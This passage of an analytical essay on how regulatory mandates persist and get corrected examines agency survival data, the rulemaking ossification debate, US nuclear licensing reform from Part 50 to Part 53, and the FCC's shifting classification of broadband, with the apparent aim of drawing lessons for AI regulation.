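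The definition of death matters just as much for international organisations. Of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 deaths, 61 were replacements by a successor and another 40 were mergers or absorptions. Without those, the share that died falls from 39% to 21%. Gray's figure of 10% is lower still, but it covers only economic organisations since 1950, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count includes organisations that ended during the two world wars. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die much less often than minor ones, and that only 21 major ones have died since 1815.

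Lewis's count is probably the best guide to what happens to new US agencies, because it follows them from their creation. It suggests that an AI agency would have a substantial chance of ending within 20 years. But none of these studies measured how long a mandate stays unchanged.

### Surviving with a different mandate

An agency can survive because Congress keeps changing its mandate. By 2013, Congress had amended the Department of Energy's 1977 founding statute more than 40 times, an average of more than once a year. But a simple count gives the same weight to a new report deadline as to a new jurisdiction, so a high count is compatible with the gridlock over major environmental statutes that Freeman and Spence described. Counts would be much more useful if they separated changes to an agency's object, jurisdiction, method or goal from routine maintenance.

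A law can also lose important provisions while staying in force. The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's 2010 health reform, is still law, but Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most consequential provisions. Some never took effect, including a tax on expensive employer health plans that Congress repealed in 2019. Scheffler traces the losses partly to trade-offs between getting the law passed and making it hard to undo. Moe's founders face the same problem, since the protections they want may lose them votes they need.

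An agency can also be abolished while its functions continue. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, in 1995, but gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. In Lewis's data the commission counts as terminated, but railway companies still had a federal regulator.

An agency can also exist in law while doing very little. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* recounts how officials from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, the US community service agency, on leave and ordered an end to almost half its grants. Congress had not abolished the agency or changed its mandate.

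Even when Congress closes an agency for being out of date, it can be hard to tell whether the agency was. The Renegotiation Board recovered excess profits from US defence contractors. Between 1951 and 1977 it returned about $1 billion to taxpayers at a cost of about $100 million. Congress had to reauthorise the Board regularly, and sometimes used the occasion to cut its budget and add loopholes. By the early 1970s the Board was examining large contractors only superficially. Then a reforming chairman took over and recoveries rose, but the Board lost its funding in 1979.

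The Board's opponents argued that thousands of government auditors now checked contracts in advance, so nobody needed to reclaim profits afterwards. Its defenders replied that the country was spending more on defence than ever. Libgober thinks it plausible that the Board was closed because it was finally becoming effective, which gave the defence industry a stronger reason to fight it. A dataset of abolished agencies would include this closure, and a reader might take it for the correction of an outdated mandate.

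### Has US rulemaking seized up?

If Congress has delegated enough authority, an agency can correct much of a misfit in its mandate by issuing rules, which avoids most of the veto points. But in an influential 1992 article, Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified". He said that courts, presidents and Congress had each demanded more of agencies since the 1970s, and that rulemaking had become so slow and expensive that agencies often avoided it.

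Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against every notice-and-comment rule that the US Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. If McGarity was right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, taken longer over them, and abandoned more of its proposals. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence of any serious or widespread problem. The department still issued many rules by historical standards, and issued them relatively quickly.

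Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all the federal agencies writing rules between 1983 and 2006. They concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed up some rules, though the effect might weaken or reverse for proposals that had been pending for a long time.

Other tests had similar results. Cary Coglianese, in the legal review journal Jotwell, cites a study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Another study, of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies, found that this did not significantly impede the agencies' policy goals.

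In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) rejects the Yackees' conclusion and criticises their dataset, the periods they compared and their standard for what counts as slow. Pierce suggests relying on people who know a particular agency's work well, and says a great many of them consider ossification a serious problem.

The two sides may be partly talking about different rules. The Yackees have good evidence that agencies can still produce ordinary rules in reasonable time. But a count of proposed rules leaves out changes that agencies dropped before proposing them, and a few important rules could be stuck while hundreds of minor ones went through. Pierce's experts would know about the stuck ones, though they may also remember the worst delays best. For AI, the rare rule that changes what a regulator covers or how it tests matters more than the average federal rule, and nobody in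 this debate has measured those rare rules separately.

### Why famous failures can't give a failure rate

People who study regulation mostly learn about it from cases that someone chose to write about. Patashnik says people believe government programmes are immortal because they see Social Security and the interstate highways, not the programmes that disappeared. Lewis makes the same point about old agencies such as the US Shipping Board and the Grain Futures Administration, which few people remember. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni complains that scholars have written a lot about why NATO survived the Cold War but have hardly compared it with alliances that dissolved.

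Studying only the institutions that survived makes institutions look more durable than they are, while famous regulatory failures can make early mandates look worse than they are. Suppose governments wrote 200 early mandates and 10 of them went badly wrong. If scholars wrote histories of all 10, and of 5 that worked well enough, two-thirds of the mandates in those histories would be failures, when the true figure was 5%. The same 15 histories could also exist if 100 mandates had failed and scholars had written about only 10 of them, so we can't infer the failure rate from the histories alone.

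To find the real rate, researchers would have to list mandates when legislatures wrote them, before anyone knew how they would turn out. They would then record when each one stopped fitting and when somebody corrected it. Lewis's list of agencies shows that the listing is possible. The rest is harder, because people disagree about when a mandate stopped fitting, as they did over the Renegotiation Board.

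Nuclear licensing, telephone law, financial supervision and genetic engineering are well documented partly because they caused so much trouble. Their histories still show who blocked corrections and how many years the corrections took.

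## Nuclear licensing in the United States

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to build nuclear weapons. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and keeping it safe. Two years later, before any full-size nuclear power station had opened in the country, the AEC issued the licensing rules known as Part 50. Under these rules, which are still in force, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Until 2026, a company with a new kind of reactor had to use either Part 50 or a 1989 variant that made many of the same assumptions.

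### Rules for one kind of reactor

Almost every American power reactor is a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs cool the core with gas, molten salt or liquid sodium. Linda Cohen studied the licensing cases of 1966 to 1978 in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*. The only privately owned reactor among them that was not a light-water reactor was the gas-cooled Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado.

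The AEC's engineers wrote their general design criteria for safe plants while reviewing light-water plants. The criteria call, for example, for a system that floods the core with water if a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes. A reactor cooled by molten salt at low pressure can't fail in quite that way. Its developer had to show which criteria didn't suit the design, propose substitutes, and ask for exemptions from rules that still formally applied.

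Other rules were written for large plants. They required a minimum number of licensed operators in each control room and emergency plans that normally covered everyone within about ten miles. Both requirements could be excessive for a small reactor that shuts itself down. Requests for exemptions from the staffing rule were common enough to have their own official guidance, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists. In 2016 Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told senators that applying the rules to advanced reactors was like applying catalytic converter specifications to electric cars. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues recount her testimony in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026).

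Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, gives the US Navy, rather than the licensing rules, most of the credit for making light water dominant. The Navy chose light water for its submarines and paid for much of the development. By the end of 1960 it had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric then offered power companies light-water plants at fixed prices, and may have lost as much as $1 billion on them. By the time other designs were ready, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

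Nobody had shown that it was the best design. A 1954 survey that Cowan cites estimated that power from the cheapest reactor type would cost 6.4 mills (0.64 cents) per kilowatt-hour and power from the most expensive 10.3 mills. Its author thought even that difference might be within the margin of error.

The order of events supports Cowan. Light water had won the American market by the mid-1960s, before the AEC wrote most of its detailed requirements. It also displaced France's own gas-cooled design, under a different regulator. So the AEC based its rules on a choice that the industry had already made, and the rules then reinforced this path dependence by making it more expensive to choose anything else.

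### A mandate for safety alone

The AEC's two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956, before the commission had finished its safety review of Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, its chairman promised to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then granted the permit although its expert committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted. No radiation escaped, but the episode damaged trust in the commission.

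In 1974 Congress split the AEC. It gave the promotion of nuclear power to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. This removed the conflict between the two roles, but it also narrowed the goal of regulation. If a new requirement made reactors slightly safer but so expensive that power companies burned coal instead, the NRC was not responsible for the harm from the coal.

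*The NRC’s Problem Isn’t Caution. It’s Architecture*, an essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, blames the NRC's reading of the law more than the law itself. The 1954 act set the aim of making the greatest contribution to the general welfare. The NRC took this to mean preventing accidents, and reasoned that weighing the benefits of nuclear power would amount to promoting it. The essay describes the period after 1974 well, but it dates this reading back seventy years, which can't be right because the AEC enthusiastically promoted reactors for the first twenty.

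The commission also applies a radiation standard that the AEC adopted in 1972, which requires doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable". The standard is based on a model in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so no dose is completely safe. A plant already below the legal limit must still reduce exposure further if it reasonably can. Engineers can consider cost when deciding what is reasonable, but the standard sets no dose below which they can stop. When better shielding or a new robot makes a lower dose achievable, that dose can become the new expectation.

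### The ratchet

In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of a book defending nuclear energy, Bernard Cohen (1990) compared the rules of the 1970s and 1980s to a ratchet wrench, which tightens a bolt and never loosens it. Later critics of the NRC tend to echo his account. According to an NRC staff paper, the nuclear industry coined the term "ratcheting" to complain about seemingly random new safety requirements. The staff applied these requirements to plants they had yet to review and, if they thought safety demanded it, to plants they had already reviewed, which the paper calls a "backfit".

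One measure of the growth is the number of regulatory guides, in which the staff explain how to satisfy the rules. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the staff had issued the first guide only in November 1970. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, adds that the guides were not binding and that many early ones may have explained existing requirements. Even so, the staff issued 36 new guides on design and construction in 1973 alone and revised 30 in 1978, and no later decade was as turbulent as the 1970s.

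The materials in the plants are better evidence. According to a study that Bernard Cohen cites, regulatory requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%.

Cohen's claim that the NRC never loosened anything is a little too strong, since the agency withdrew batches of guides in 1981, 1991 and 2010. But some of these withdrawals would have made little difference to a builder, because a regulation or an industry standard by then covered the same material.

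New requirements were most disruptive when they came halfway through construction. Builders sometimes had to fit more equipment into rooms whose walls were already up, or chip out concrete they had already poured. Some added features that weren't yet required, in case a later rule required them. Cohen gives the example of two pipes that are in each other's way. A supervisor would once have moved one a few inches. Under the stricter rules, the pipefitters had to wait while engineers at head office recalculated how the pipe would behave in an earthquake.

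The NRC tried to limit backfits. In November 1981 it set up a committee of senior managers to review requirements that affected many plants, and it began requiring written estimates of costs and safety benefits. GAO found that staff still imposed some backfits outside this system because managers and technical staff disagreed about what counted as one. The NRC issued a formal rule in 1985. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) records that a federal appeals court struck the rule down two years later because it allowed the NRC to consider economic costs where the law did not. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988, this time allowing costs to be considered only for improvements beyond the basic level of protection that the law requires.

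By then the rule had little left to affect, because power companies had stopped ordering reactors in 1978. The rule also left in place the requirements the NRC had added in the 1970s and only made it harder to add new ones.

### How much of the cost came from regulation

Large plants finished in the early 1970s typically cost about $170 million. Those finished in 1983 averaged $1.7 billion, although consumer prices had slightly more than doubled. Economists have argued about regulation's share of the increase since at least 1980, when Paik and Schriver published one of the first estimates.

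Bernard Cohen concluded that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant. He reasoned that labour and materials had roughly doubled in price after inflation. The time from planning to completion had also grown from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, which he reasoned had roughly doubled the final bill again through interest and rising prices. One problem with this estimate is that it assumes regulation caused all of the extra work and delay. Another is that the effect of a long schedule depends on inflation and interest rates, although Cohen says the result leaves inflation aside. By his figures, inflation rose from 4% to 12% between 1973 and 1980, so a plant would have cost a good deal more even on the old schedule.

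Cohen's own data also show that some builders coped much better than others. In 1987, labour cost about $1,520 per kilowatt of capacity at a typical plant and about $660 at the cheapest group of plants, although both used much the same materials and had the same regulator. Field supervision cost nearly five times as much at the typical plant. Cohen thinks the difference came from rule changes that caught some plants mid-construction. Bad management could also explain it, and some plants probably suffered from both.

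In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tracked 61 cost items for a plant built around one standard Westinghouse reactor. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, although the reactor had stayed the same.

They also estimated that on-site safety regulation explained about 30% of the rise from 1976 to 2017 in the direct cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor. That cost was only 3% to 4% of the cost of the plant in 1976 and 1987. About another 30% of the rise came from redesign, and the remaining 40% or so came from worsening performance on site. The researchers acknowledge that safety rules may also have influenced the redesign and the worsening performance.

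The paper doesn't give the share of a whole plant's cost increase that came from regulation. For the indirect costs, it quotes a 1988 government explanation that mostly lists new rules and builders' reactions to them: redesigns, rework, inspections and low morale. Neither source gives a figure for each cause. Judging only from that list, I would guess that regulation accounts for well over 30% of the increase in indirect costs.

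Part of the difficulty is that either poor management or changing regulation can explain wasted labor. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel installed per hour of work fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. Nuclear productivity fell five to six times as fast as productivity in construction generally. Interviews from the time showed that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. These problems suggest poor management, but a project that keeps being redesigned to meet new rules is also harder to manage.

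Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* points out that costs rose with each new class of reactor in France, so the variety of American designs can't be the whole explanation. But costs in Japan stayed roughly stable from 1980 to 2011, so it was evidently possible to regulate nuclear power without costs rising as they did in the United States.

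### What the scrutiny bought

Many of the new requirements addressed real gaps in knowledge. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926. Regulators had to judge reactors more than four times as large as any that had been properly tried.

After construction had started at the Diablo Canyon site in California, geologists reported a fault a few miles offshore. A regulator that refused on principle to change its demands during construction would have had to ignore the fault. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) note in *Fission for Algorithms* that even the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which pioneered the calculation of accident probabilities, overlooked earthquakes and ageing equipment.

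New knowledge sometimes supported looser requirements. Bernard Cohen says that research in the late 1970s found that emergency cooling systems worked better than expected. A regulator responding only to new knowledge would have relaxed some requirements as well as tightening others, and this is Cohen's best argument that public fear was driving the process.

The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for companies that applied in 1966 to almost 38 months for those that applied in 1970. The industry accused opponents of nuclear power, who often took part in the hearings, of stalling. Linda Cohen found instead that procedural tricks mostly failed, and that the delays came mainly from staff working through serious questions about safety and the environment. By Benson's account of her results, officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, yet cases with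 objections about accidents still took 11 months longer. The staff apparently had to do a lot of work before they could dismiss these objections.

Benson then asked whether slower licensing produced safer plants. He used monthly counts of the incidents that operators must report to the NRC, from 115 reactors between 1984 and 2020. He compared reactors in the same year and adjusted for age, size and the builders' experience. Reactors whose operating licence reviews took 1% longer reported about 0.4% fewer incidents. The average review grew from 21 months to 82 as regulation tightened, which corresponds to about 42% fewer incidents.

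That is a large effect if the longer reviews caused it, but Benson says he can't show that they did. Longer reviews for construction permits had no visible benefit, and neither did objections from state governments. Most of the incidents were minor, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown. Counting incidents at reactors that opened also leaves out the pollution from coal plants that ran in place of reactors that never opened.

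### Rewriting the rules

The NRC knew early that its rules might not suit future reactors, and it issued a policy statement on advanced designs in 1986. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences found the licensing framework badly suited to reactors with passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps and operators.

The NRC's first big reform, a 1989 alternative licensing process called Part 52, dealt with the ratchet. It let a company get a single licence to build and operate a reactor, so that the NRC would not approve construction and then demand changes to a finished plant. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia were the first reactors to go through the process. Their builders found they needed 180 mostly small design changes, and each one had to go through the NRC's amendment procedure, so the protection against new demands had also made the design hard to correct.

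By the mid-2010s several companies wanted to build reactors that didn't use light water, and they asked Congress for licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. In 2018 researchers at MIT who favoured nuclear power predicted that new rules would take years to write and probably wouldn't make licensing faster. Congress ordered them anyway in a statute that became law in January 2019 and set a deadline of the end of 2027.

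The NRC held more than 30 public meetings, and some companies called the early drafts of the rule, Part 53, unusable. The agency published a formal proposal in October 2024 and approved the final version in March 2026, and the rule took effect on 29 April. NRC (2026) describes it as the first major update to reactor licensing standards since 1956.

Part 53 drops the general design criteria. Applicants instead analyse what could go wrong with their particular reactor and show how the design deals with it. They can justify a smaller staff and, in some cases, a site closer to where people live. Applicants can still choose Parts 50 or 52 instead. Part 53 excludes fusion machines, for which the NRC is writing separate rules, so even a framework meant to suit any reactor has a limited scope that later technology could make impractical.

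An NRC official expects reviews under Part 53 to take at most 18 months and applications to cost at most half as much, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). But the NRC had already finished its technical review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule, without Part 53. That gives the MIT researchers some support, and more staff attention and better preparation may matter as much as new rules.

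Congress corrected the NRC's goal separately, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the agency to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. The agency's lawyers still argued that it had no authority to consider benefits in its decisions, and the commissioners had to vote to change the mission statement in January 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to review and rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, set deadlines for licensing decisions, and reconsider its radiation standard. The NRC has responded with more than 25 new rulemakings.

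### Has reform gone too far?

Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing, but they worry that so many changes at once could slow the NRC down and damage public trust in it. Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in 2025, and the Supreme Court's later ruling on the FTC probably means that presidents can dismiss commissioners at will. The White House now also reviews the NRC's rules before publication. As a result, the agency can no longer share early drafts with the public, which used to help it find mistakes. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, has warned that the dismissal and the presence of Elon Musk's former department at the NRC could undermine public support for nuclear power.

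Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object more fundamentally. They say that AI companies want electricity for their data centres sooner than anyone can safely build reactors, and that governments are weakening proven safety standards to help them. Several of these companies also invest in the firms that would supply the reactors. In their view, the United States is giving up the independence that Congress created the NRC to protect.

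The two sides differ most clearly on the radiation standard. In 2021 the NRC refused to change it, while admitting that harm at very low doses is generally impossible to detect. Scientists at the Idaho National Laboratory recommended in 2025 that the NRC drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement below a fixed limit. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that nobody has a well-tested replacement. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a compromise. It would keep the assumption that any dose may be harmful, but replace the open-ended duty to reduce doses with requirements that depend on the size of the dose.

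Hardly any of the new reactors have been built, so it is too early to know whether any of this has made reactors less safe. The concern about independence seems stronger to me than the concern about any one standard, because the NRC can restore a standard through another rulemaking. The AEC never recovered the public's trust, and Congress had to replace it.

### How long the corrections took

The revision time depends on when one thinks the rules stopped fitting. The dates below start from the first clear complaint or official finding.

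| Problem | First clear sign | Correction | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing rules that assumed conventional light-water plants | National Academy of Sciences finding, 1992 | Part 53, 2026 | 34 |
| Excessive attention to minor rules at running plants | Survey of operators, 1981 | New oversight process, 2000 | 19 |
| Duty to keep reducing radiation doses | Petitions to the NRC, 2015 | Proposed change, July 2026 | 11 so far |

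The 34 years overstate the harm, since few companies tried to license an unconventional reactor before the mid-2010s. Counting from then gives about 10 years, and counting from the 2019 statute gives 7. But these shorter figures may understate the harm, because the rules may have discouraged some companies from trying.

The light-water assumptions and the narrow goal are examples of lock-in, because they did not change when reactor designs and the reasons for wanting nuclear power did. The backfits and the radiation standard are examples of the ratchet. A single new rulebook could largely fix the lock-in for future reactors, but undoing the ratchet means arguing over each requirement with people who can point to some risk it reduces.

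Congress was less of an obstacle than veto-point theory suggests. The NRC already had the legal power to write technology-neutral rules, and in 2016 one of its managers told the Senate that a new framework was coming. But the agency lacked a strong reason to hurry. Its staff knew light-water reactors, and the companies that already owned them had little to gain from new rules for their future competitors.

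The owners of existing plants got faster results when they were the ones who wanted a change. They had complained about petty enforcement for nearly twenty years when, in 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third. Within two years, the NRC replaced its whole system for overseeing running plants without a new statute, and both the industry and a prominent safety critic praised the result.

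## Telephone law and the internet

The 1934 Communications Act put telephone companies and broadcasters under one new regulator, the FCC, but gave them different rules in separate titles. Title II covers common carriers, companies that carry other people's messages for a fee. A common carrier has to serve anyone who asks, at reasonable prices, without favouring some customers over others. Congress took most of this from railway law. Title III covers radio and, later, television. A broadcaster needs a licence to use a frequency but chooses what to transmit, and the Act states that broadcasters are not common carriers.

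By the mid-1960s, companies were renting out time on large computers to customers who connected by telephone. A firm might send its staff's hours down the line and get back finished payslips. Title II plainly applied to the line. But the computer's owner was neither broadcasting nor carrying messages between customers, since the machine returned something different from what the customer had sent. The FCC could still have claimed power over the computer, because the Act covers interstate communication by wire in general.

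### The Computer Inquiries

The FCC opened its first Computer Inquiry in 1966, three years before researchers linked the first computers of the network that grew into the internet. According to *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), the commission concluded that the Communications Act gave it wide discretion over services offered by wire but didn't oblige it to regulate everything within its jurisdiction. Many companies already sold data processing and new ones could easily enter the market, so in 1971 the commission decided not to regulate the business.

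Telephone companies were a harder problem because they owned the lines that every data company needed and could use profits from telephone customers to undercut rivals in data processing. The FCC let them sell data processing only through separate affiliates, which could not sell their services back to the parent company. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, out of the business entirely. Rich (2006) remarks in *Brand X and the Wireline Broadband Report and Order* that hardly anyone today would call these rules limited.

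When a service mixed communication with processing, the FCC asked which of the two was the main part. It isn't obvious which was the main part if, for example, a company stored a customer's message overnight, converted it for a different kind of machine and delivered it in the morning. Such cases multiplied in the late 1970s, when small computers began to do work that had previously needed a mainframe.

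The second inquiry replaced this test in 1980. "Basic" service now meant only the capacity to move information. A service was "enhanced" if a computer also changed the content or format of what the customer sent, supplied new information, or let the customer use stored information. Any one of these took the service out of Title II, so the overnight message service counted as enhanced without anyone having to weigh its parts. The FCC also dropped the requirement for separate subsidiaries, except at AT&T.

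In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC replaced the remaining separation rules with duties to connect rival data companies on comparable terms. An appeals court threw out that order in 1990 and sent it back to the FCC. But the distinction between basic and enhanced services, which another court had upheld in 1982, remained in place.

The FCC replaced its outdated definition within nine years of adopting it, without new legislation from Congress. The NRC also had the legal power to replace its light-water assumptions, but took decades to do so. The FCC probably moved faster partly because computer companies and their business customers badly wanted a clear answer, while few companies were trying to license unusual reactors.

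### How much the inquiries helped

Oxman, who was an FCC lawyer when he wrote the paper, credits the commission with creating the conditions for the internet to grow. If data processing had come under Title II, a company might have had to file its prices with the government before offering each new service. This would plausibly have slowed down email and the web.

The law professor John Blevins argues in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"* (2016) that the Computer Inquiries get too much of the credit, and that less celebrated decisions to open up the telephone business mattered more.

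Oxman's own history partly supports this. The FCC made telephone companies let customers attach their own equipment, which later included modems. It exempted data companies from the access charges that long-distance carriers paid to local telephone companies, which kept dial-up internet access cheap. It also let competitors such as MCI sell long-distance lines. An unregulated data company would still have struggled if AT&T had controlled the modem and set the per-minute price of going online.

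We can't rerun the history with only some of these decisions, so we can't say exactly how much each one contributed. But Oxman's name for the whole policy, "unregulation", is misleading, because the FCC left the data companies alone while quite heavily regulating the lines they depended on. Both sides of the later argument about broadband could therefore claim to be defending the policy that had built the internet.

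### Writing the line into law

Congress wrote the FCC's distinction into law in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Basic services became "telecommunications services" and enhanced services became "information services". The wording was already fourteen years old, since it closely followed the 1982 court decree that broke up AT&T.

The legal distinction between telecommunications and information services suited the internet of 1996 well. A customer at home used one company's telephone line to dial into the computers of another, such as America Online. The telephone company sold telecommunications and America Online sold an information service. Within a few years, cable and telephone companies were selling fast connections that combined the line and internet access in one product.

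The legislators who negotiated the final text recorded in their report the Senate's intention that the FCC would have "continued flexibility" to modify its definition as technology changed. The Act itself doesn't include this statement and only defines the two services. This omission made little difference while judges deferred to the agency's reading of unclear words, but it mattered a great deal once they stopped.

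Disagreement about the definitions began almost immediately. Senators Ted Stevens and Conrad Burns told the FCC that anyone who transmits information of the user's choosing should count as a telecommunications carrier. The commission rejected this view in 1998. It also decided that the two categories were mutually exclusive, so a service that combined transmission with something else had to go entirely into one of them.

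### Why broadband fits either definition

The 1996 Act defines telecommunications as sending information the user has chosen, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". It defines a telecommunications service as offering this to the public for a fee, "regardless of the facilities used". It defines an information service as offering "a capability" for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise using information "via telecommunications".

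Suppose somebody at home types in a newspaper's web address. On one reading, the broadband company is providing telecommunications, because the customer has chosen a point and the company carries the newspaper's page back unaltered. The company also does some computing. It looks up the numerical address for the newspaper's name, and it may keep copies of popular pages nearby so that they load faster. But the definition of an information service excludes computing used to manage or operate a telecommunications system, and that exclusion arguably covers these tasks.

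On the other reading, customers pay a broadband company to be able to find, read, store and publish things online, not just to move signals. Those activities are almost exactly the ones in the statutory list. The address lookup and the stored copies help to provide that capability, and the transmission is part of it. Every information service includes transmission, because the Act defines such a service as working "via telecommunications".

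Much of the dispute is about the meaning of the word "offering". When the Supreme Court considered it in 2005, Justice Clarence Thomas compared broadband to a car. A dealer offers cars, and would not normally say that he also offers engines. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, compared it to a pizzeria that delivers. Customers would be surprised to hear that such a pizzeria doesn't offer delivery. Both comparisons are fair, but they differ in whether the customer thinks of the connection as a separate thing, and many customers have probably never considered that.

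### From the cable order to the Sixth Circuit

In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was an information service with no separate offer of telecommunications. It wanted to keep regulation light so that companies would build networks. An appeals court in California disagreed, following its own earlier reading of the Act, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *Brand X* (2005). The majority found the definition ambiguous and the FCC's reading reasonable. As the Congressional Research Service stresses, the Court also held that the FCC could change its mind later if it gave adequate reasons. Soon afterwards, the FCC classified broadband over telephone lines as an information service too.

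This left the commission with little power over broadband just as it began to want some. Net neutrality is the principle that a broadband company should not block websites or services, slow them down, or favour some over others. In 2008 the FCC ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with customers' file-sharing. It relied on ancillary authority, an implied power to do what its express duties require. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the order down because the FCC had not connected it to any express duty.

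The commission adopted general net neutrality rules later that year, and in 2014 the same court struck down the most important ones. The court accepted that the FCC had some authority over broadband and upheld a rule requiring companies to disclose how they managed traffic. But it found that the bans on blocking and discrimination treated broadband companies as common carriers, which the Act doesn't allow for companies selling an information service. The FCC could impose those bans only if it first reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service.

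| Year | Who decided | Category chosen or upheld | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FCC, Democratic majority | Telecommunications service | Customers mainly buy transmission to places they choose |
| 2016 | Appeals court in Washington | Telecommunications service | Ambiguous text, reasonable reading by the agency |
| 2017 | FCC, Republican majority | Information service | Customers buy a capability to use information, and heavier regulation discourages investment |
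| 2019 | Appeals court in Washington | Information service | Ambiguous text, reasonable reading by the agency |
| 2024 | FCC, Democratic majority | Telecommunications service | Much the same as in 2015 |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit appeals court | Information service | The court's own reading of the text |

The same court upheld opposite answers three years apart, which was quite consistent under the old doctrine of deference.

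The FCC put broadband back into the telecommunications category in April 2024, and two months later the Supreme Court ended deference in *Loper Bright*. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit became the first court to decide broadband's category for itself. It focused on the words "offering a capability" and held that broadband companies plainly give customers the capability to obtain other people's content by connecting them to it. The judges wrote that *Loper Bright* meant they could "end the FCC's vacillations".

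They did not think *Brand X* settled the matter, even though it had reached the same answer, because it had approved a different FCC order. They also saw no need to ask whether net neutrality was a major question.

Supporters of the 2024 rules can fairly object that an ordinary telephone line also gives people a capability to obtain information, for example by calling a recorded weather forecast. If connecting people to information is enough, it is hard to see why telephone service belongs in the other category. The court's reading is reasonable, but the text looks much less clear than the court suggests.

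The FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the decision. A future commission that wants to reclassify broadband will probably need a new statute or a more sympathetic court. Members of Congress have introduced bills to put broadband in each category, and others to create modest net neutrality rules that don't depend on either category. None has become law, as veto-point theory would predict.

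### What the uncertainty cost

Companies that lay cable need decades to earn back their money, so frequent changes to the rules could plausibly make them invest less. Studies disagree about whether this happened.

In *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* (2017), George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, estimated that the threat of common carrier regulation reduced telecommunications investment by 20% to 30% between 2011 and 2015. He compared telecommunications with industries where investment had previously followed a similar path. He counted from 2010, when the FCC first seriously discussed reclassifying broadband, so his estimate includes the effects of both uncertainty and actual rules.

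In *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020), Christopher Hooton, an economist who had worked for a trade group of internet companies, found no effect on investment from either the 2010 or the 2015 US rules. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues studied 32 rich countries from 2003 to 2019 in *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2022) and found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre by roughly 22% to 25%.

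Ford's result depends heavily on which industries he chose for comparison. Telecommunications companies invest in bursts, for instance when they build a new generation of mobile network, and other industries were recovering from a recession during the same years. The international study is less exposed to these problems, though countries that adopt net neutrality rules may differ from others in ways that also affect investment.

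None of the three separates the effect of strict rules from that of constantly changing ones. If the international result is right, it mostly suggests that the rules themselves were expensive, because European Union countries make up much of the sample and their rules have been fairly stable since 2016. The cost of the reversals alone is therefore unknown, though they did not prevent broadband from reaching most American homes.

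The reversals also left companies that had wanted one light national rule with several state ones. When the FCC gave up its power over broadband in 2017, it tried to stop the states from making their own rules. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that blanket ban in 2019, because an agency generally can't override state law in an area it has no power to regulate. California, Washington state and New York have their own net neutrality laws.

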